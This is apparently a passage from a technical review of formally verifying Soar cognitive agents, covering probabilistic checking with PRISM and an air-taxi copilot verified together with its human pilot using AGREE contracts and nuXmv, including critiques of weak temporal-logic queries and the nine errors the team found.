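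These figures make it plausible that a Soar agent with hundreds of rules could be checked, but they come from an easy case. Counting follows nearly a single path, so a thousand rules produce only about 17,000 states. A drone's link can fail at any moment over any kind of ground, and each possibility adds runs to the search. The number of situations an agent can face may matter more than how many rules it has. Langenfeld and colleagues also translated their models by hand and assumed perfect memory, leaving out the numerical part of ACT-R that governs forgetting.

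Their design separates the architecture from the rules, which would suit Soar. When a rule's conditions hold, its automaton raises a flag but does not fire the rule. A separate automaton for the architecture selects one of the flagged rules to fire, and UPPAAL explores every possible selection. In the 2018 Soar translation, by contrast, proposing an operator also selected it. The separation lets engineers write the architecture's decision procedure once, inspect it, and reuse it with any set of rules.

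### Random choices

Exploring every selection is not enough if some selections are much more likely than others. When Soar picks at random among indifferent operators, a yes/no query can show that a pick leads to trouble, but not whether this happens on one flight in two or one in a million.

Reinforcement learning makes the question more pressing, because it gives operators numerical values that Soar can turn into probabilities. Under one scheme, the Boltzmann distribution, the probability of selecting operator *i* is

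P(*i*) = e^(*vᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*vⱼ*/*T*)

where *vᵢ* is the operator's learned value and *T*, the temperature, determines how strongly the agent favors high values. Suppose the two-minute timer has a value of 1 and the four-minute timer a value of 0. At a temperature of 1, the agent selects the two-minute timer 73% of the time, and at 0.25 it does so 98% of the time.

Suppose that the drone loses its link 90 seconds before it reaches a town. With the two-minute timer, it turns back after 30 seconds over the town. With the four-minute timer, it turns back after 150 seconds over the town, which breaks the one-minute limit. A yes/no check reports the same violation at both temperatures, although the probability of the violation is 27% at the first and about 2% at the second.

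PRISM is a model checker for systems with probabilistic behavior. It can return the probability that a property holds instead of a yes or no (*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, 2016). In 2026, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues published a framework for translating Soar into PRISM. Soar's *Publications* lists the work as *Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models*.

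The work belongs to MATRICS, a project led by Collins Aerospace and funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. It concerns mixed-reality equipment, which overlays virtual objects on the user's view of the real world, and attacks that exploit the user's mind, such as by overwhelming a soldier with false alarms. A cognitive model can represent the user, whose reactions vary from one occasion to the next.

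The probabilities PRISM computes depend on the probabilities put into the model. Some of these are known exactly. If Soar picks at random between two indifferent operators, each has a probability of one half. Others, such as the chance that a radio link returns within two minutes or that a person overlooks an alarm, have to come from data. If the drone keeps learning, its operator values change, so the 2% in the example would hold only until the next round of training.

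## An air-taxi copilot checked together with its human pilot

In their 2021 air-taxi study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues modeled the human pilot and the Soar agent together, so they could also look for failures in how the two interact, such as a warning that the pilot never answers. The airliner copilot model did not include a human pilot, and the drone had no pilot. For the air-taxi study, the team used the X-Plane simulator to fly an AgustaWestland AW609, a tilt-rotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane.

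The team based the division of work on crew resource management, the teamwork training that airline crews receive. The agent waits for the pilot to acknowledge its reports, and the pilot has final authority over every decision.

In the first of two scenarios, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The aircraft also gets its position from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's own motion. The agent detects that the GPS position differs from the other two, determines the position without GPS and tells the pilot, who can accept or reject the diagnosis. In the second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot notices it and aborts the landing. The agent then presents the best alternative site and the reasons for choosing it, and the pilot accepts the site or asks for other options.

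A separate Java program does the calculations. It compares the sensors' positions, finds routes over less populated areas and identifies nearby airports. This keeps arithmetic out of the Soar rules and makes the agent easier to verify, but the proofs about the agent assume the Java program's results are correct.

### A contract for the pilot and one for the agent

The team proves that the pilot and agent behave safely together if each satisfies its contract, and separately checks that the Soar agent satisfies its contract.

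For the first layer, the team described the system in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), a standard notation for an embedded system's components and their connections. They wrote the contracts in AGREE (Assume Guarantee REasoning Environment), a verification tool for AADL models. Collins Aerospace (2025) defines an assumption as a condition that a component's environment is expected to meet, and a guarantee as a limit on what the component does when its assumptions hold.

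AGREE checks whether the guarantees of the parts imply a property of the whole, without looking inside the parts. This compositional approach is a response to state explosion. Three components with 1,000 states each can have a billion combined states, but engineers who check them separately face only 3,000, plus a check that the contracts fit together. Cofer, Backes and colleagues (2016) recommended dividing verification this way in *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* because it had become the most costly part of developing complex safety-critical software.

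With shortened names, the pilot's guarantee for the first sensor is:

```
prev(not Sensor1_Reliable, false)
   <=> (Response = Agree or Response = Disagree)
```

Here `prev` gives the value from one step earlier, or `false` at the first step, and `<=>` means that the two sides are both true or both false. The pilot must therefore answer on the step after a warning and at no other time, so answering even one step late breaks the contract.

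The proof depends on assumptions about the pilot's behavior. The team calls these "requirements," in quotation marks; engineers can't impose actual requirements on a person. The interface can enforce some of the assumptions, for example by graying out the abort button when the aircraft is not landing. Others, such as the assumption that the pilot answers warnings promptly, need evidence from people flying the simulator. In the 2021 study, the team left late and missing answers to future work.

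Under the agent's contract, a sensor counts as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. The agent changes the active sensor (the one in use) only if the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable sensor is available. From the two contracts, AGREE proved nine properties of the team:

1. The pilot responds to the agent's warnings about sensors.
2. GPS is never the only reliable sensor.
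3. The lidar is never the only reliable sensor.
4. The IMU is never the only reliable sensor.
5. The agent recommends the active sensor unless that sensor becomes unreliable.
6. If the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the agent has recommended another, the recommended sensor becomes active.
7. If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor stays the same.
8. If an unreliable sensor is active, then the pilot disagreed with the agent, or the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.
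9. The active sensor is one of those on board.

Property 1 nearly repeats the pilot's contract, so its proof adds little. Properties 2 to 4 follow from the definition of reliability, because if GPS is close to the lidar, then the lidar is close to GPS, and both count as reliable. None of the nine properties covers a weakness in this definition. If GPS and the lidar were wrong in the same direction by a similar amount, the agent would trust both and reject the correct IMU.

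Property 8 needs both contracts. Suppose GPS was unreliable one step ago and is still unreliable and active. The pilot has had a warning and must answer now. If the pilot disagrees, the property holds. If the pilot agrees, the agent must switch to the sensor it recommended, so GPS can remain active only if there was no reliable sensor to recommend.

### One state machine for all the rules

For the second layer, the team wrote a translator from Soar to nuXmv. Their UPPAAL translator gave every rule its own automaton, but the new one combines all the rules into a single state machine. nuXmv also accepts real numbers, so a throttle setting of 0.9 can be left unchanged.

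The machine has two states, `start` and `run`. It moves to `run` when the conditions of some rule hold, and there it updates the variables. The rule that proposes takeoff becomes part of the definition of one variable, the operator name. In simplified form, the definition is:

```
next(operator) = case
   machine = run & phase = takeoff
     & mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
   TRUE : operator;
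esac;
```

nuXmv goes through the list from top to bottom, and the first line whose condition is true supplies the variable's next value. The last line keeps the old value if no other line applies. Another propose rule adds a line to the list instead of a new automaton. Two proposals can no longer overwrite each other, because only one line takes effect.

The order of the lines now represents Soar's preferences. The translator places operators with a priority at the top and the rest at the bottom. It records only whether an operator has a priority, so it cannot express that one operator is better than a second, which is better than a third. If two operators without priority are both possible, the model always selects the one higher in the list. Soar could reach an impasse or pick one at random, so a proof about the model might cover only one of the agent's possible choices. As in the UPPAAL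 model, an operator also stays selected after its conditions stop holding.

### Fifty queries

The team wrote most of its nuXmv queries in linear temporal logic, in which a formula has to hold on every run of the model. It has these operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G p` | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| `F p` | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| `X p` | *p* holds at the next step |
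| `p U q` | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step until then |
| `p S q` | *q* holds now or held earlier, and *p* has held at every step since |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario, which took between 6 and 67 steps of execution, and 26 on the aborted landing, which took between 44 and 140. They don't report running times or numbers of states, so it is hard to tell from these figures how well the method would work on a larger agent.

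The most important query represents the rule that the agent may not change sensors on its own. With shortened names, it reads:

```
LTLSPEC (sensor_to_use = nil U
   (pilot_decision = agree
      & (operator = gps_error | operator = lidar_error
         | operator = imu_error)))
```

The value `nil` means that the agent has not yet chosen a replacement sensor. The formula requires the value to stay `nil` until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees, and nuXmv proved that this holds. The authors acknowledge that the formula captures the intent of the AGREE requirement but doesn't match it exactly. For example, the formula covers only the first change of sensor, while the AGREE version applies at every step.

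The operator `U` causes a less obvious problem, because it requires the second condition to come true eventually. If the formula holds on every run, then every run in the model must include a fault that the pilot accepts. The proof therefore leaves out a pilot who keeps disagreeing, which is the case where the pilot's final authority matters most. Adding an alternative would fix this:

```
G (sensor_to_use = nil) | (sensor_to_use = nil U ...)
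```

The team specified responses to events with the pattern `G(p -> F q)`, which is equivalent to UPPAAL's leads-to query. For example, whenever the agent selects the operator for an excessive GPS error, it must eventually mark the sensor as unreliable.

For abnormal situations, however, the paper prints the pattern `F(X p -> q)`, which is far weaker. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, and `F` only requires the implication to be true at one step. The formula therefore holds if *p* is false at some step after the first, even if *q* never happens.

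In the paper's example, *p* means that a counter for the switch to lidar is at most 5, and *q* means that the agent is using lidar. If the agent misses the deadline and the counter reaches 6, *p* becomes false and the formula becomes true, so the query succeeds because of the delay it was meant to catch. A formula such as `G(counter > 5 -> sensor_to_use = lidar)` would catch the delay. The printed pattern may be loose shorthand for what the team ran, but a proof of it as written would offer almost no assurance.

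The results also depend on the input template, which linked the throttle to altitude using data from X-Plane and set the thresholds for sensor errors. When the team removed the template, nuXmv found a counterexample in which the throttle reached its maximum while the altitude stayed at zero. In another, the sensors failed but returned to normal before the agent diagnosed the fault.

The first counterexample arises only because the model doesn't include physics. The second could happen over a real city, where an aircraft might soon fly past the building blocking its GPS signal. If the template excludes such brief faults, the proofs don't show how the agent would handle them.

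### Nine errors

Simulation and formal verification together turned up nine errors:

| | Where | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | It did not handle the pilot's agreement or disagreement, because the Java program was doing so |
| 2 | Agent | Its conditions covered a throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle went past 1.0 |
| 3 | Agent | It did not respond to the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
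| 4 | Translator | It translated the `superstate` attribute, which the model did not need |
| 5 | Agent | It did not reset the abort flag after dealing with the abort |
| 6 | Translator | It declared some real-valued variables as integers |
| 7 | Agent's requirements | Misplaced parentheses affected the choice of recommended sensor |
| 8 | Pilot's "requirements" | The pilot selected a landing option one step too late |
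| 9 | Agent | It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it |

Errors 1, 3 and 8 concern the exchange between pilot and agent, which supports the team's decision to include the human. Error 1 would be easy to miss in a simulator, where the Java program compensates for the missing rule. Error 2 is also hard to find by testing, because the throttle might jump from 0.89 to 0.91 on every flight.

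Error 6 was the most dangerous for the method itself. Soar variables have no declared types, so the translator has to infer them from the values in the rules. It got the type of the air-brake variable wrong, and the checker then proved every property that should have failed. The paper doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a rule setting an integer variable to 0.5 leaves the model with no legal next step. The model then has no complete runs, so any statement about all its runs is trivially true. The team became suspicious because the properties were proved immediately. A simple precaution is to include some properties known to be false and confirm that the checker rejects them.

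The team found error 9 while mapping the AGREE requirements to nuXmv. They had to map the requirements by intent because both the languages and the designs differed. AGREE formulas can refer to a variable's previous value with `prev`, and nuXmv properties have no equally direct way to do this. The team had also developed the Soar agent in parallel with the architecture model, and the agent did not represent a recommended sensor, which several of the nine team properties rely on.

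AGREE's proofs apply to any agent that satisfies the contract, but the Soar agent described in 2021 did not, because it could propose switching to an unreliable sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend building future agents from the architecture model and keeping the two consistent. That would be better than relying on someone to notice differences during translation.

The agent also sometimes repeated an operation because the Java program had not yet carried out the first command. The team solved this by storing a copy of each command and blocking repeats until the command took effect.

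### A silent pilot and a copilot that learns

The 2021 proofs assumed a pilot who always answers on time. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes how the NASA project then examined faults such as a delayed response, using AMASE (Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering), a tool that adds faults to AGREE models.

Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, give the details of one such analysis, in which the pilot does not answer at all. Two team requirements fail. The first is that the pilot responds, which fails by definition. The second is property 8, for which AMASE produced a counterexample of two steps:

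1. Sensor 1 is active and unreliable, and sensor 2 is available as a reliable replacement. The pilot gives no answer.
2. Sensor 1 is still active and unreliable, and the pilot is still silent.

None of the three exceptions in property 8 applies, because the pilot has not disagreed, the fault is not new, and a reliable sensor was available. An agent that satisfies its contract and waits for permission therefore keeps using a bad sensor as long as the pilot says nothing.

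The 2025 agent can switch sensors by itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This is sensible when the pilot is incapacitated or overloaded, but it changes what final authority means, because the pilot's silence now counts as consent. It may not remove the counterexample either, because the errors there are in the two intermediate ranges and the automatic switch appears to be meant for the most serious range.

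The same agent learns when a pilot wants to be warned. Soar's *Publications* lists a 2023 conference paper on this work by Narayan, Ganeriwala and colleagues, followed by a 2025 article in *Systems Engineering*. Sensor errors are divided into four ranges. The agent never warns in the normal range and always warns in the safety range. In the two ranges between them, levels 1 and 2, it uses reinforcement learning to learn from the pilot's reactions. The display shows the pilot what the agent has learned, with red for levels that trigger a warning and green for those that do not.

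This is a promising way to combine learning with proof. If the rules for the two outer ranges are fixed, engineers can prove that the agent always warns of a serious error, whatever it has learned about the middle range. They would not need to repeat that proof each time the agent learns something, as they would for a drone that can add arbitrary rules. Davis reports that the team proved each requirement for an agent that had learned a pilot's preferred warning threshold. The 2025 architecture model includes the messages between pilot and agent that allow learning, but not how the pilot's answer changes the likelihood of later warnings.

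The evidence that the agent learns the right preferences is less convincing. Ganeriwala and colleagues used a scripted pilot and scored the agent +1 when its decision matched the script and −1 when it did not. They conclude that the agent adapted successfully, but their account of what it was supposed to learn is inconsistent. In their table of preferences, the pilot wants GPS warnings at level 1 but not at level 2, but in their description of the experiment, the pilot wants a warning whenever the error reaches level 2.

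The reported scores are inconclusive. The agent gave "Warn Low" a score of 0.95 for the IMU and −1.00 for the lidar. If "low" means level 1, both scores are the opposite of what the table shows, where the pilot wants low-level warnings from the lidar but not from the IMU. A trial with real pilots would be harder, because people are less consistent than a script and may reject a correct warning when they are busy.

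*Compositional Reasoning over System Architectures with Integrated Cognitive Models* (2026), by Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, replaces the simple pilot contract with a richer model of the pilot. The paper is part of MATRICS, the mixed-reality security project. A cognitive model can represent a pilot who answers late because several alarms are competing for attention, a case the 2021 contract excluded by assumption. The model itself needs supporting evidence, and the project plans to use research with human subjects to validate its approach.
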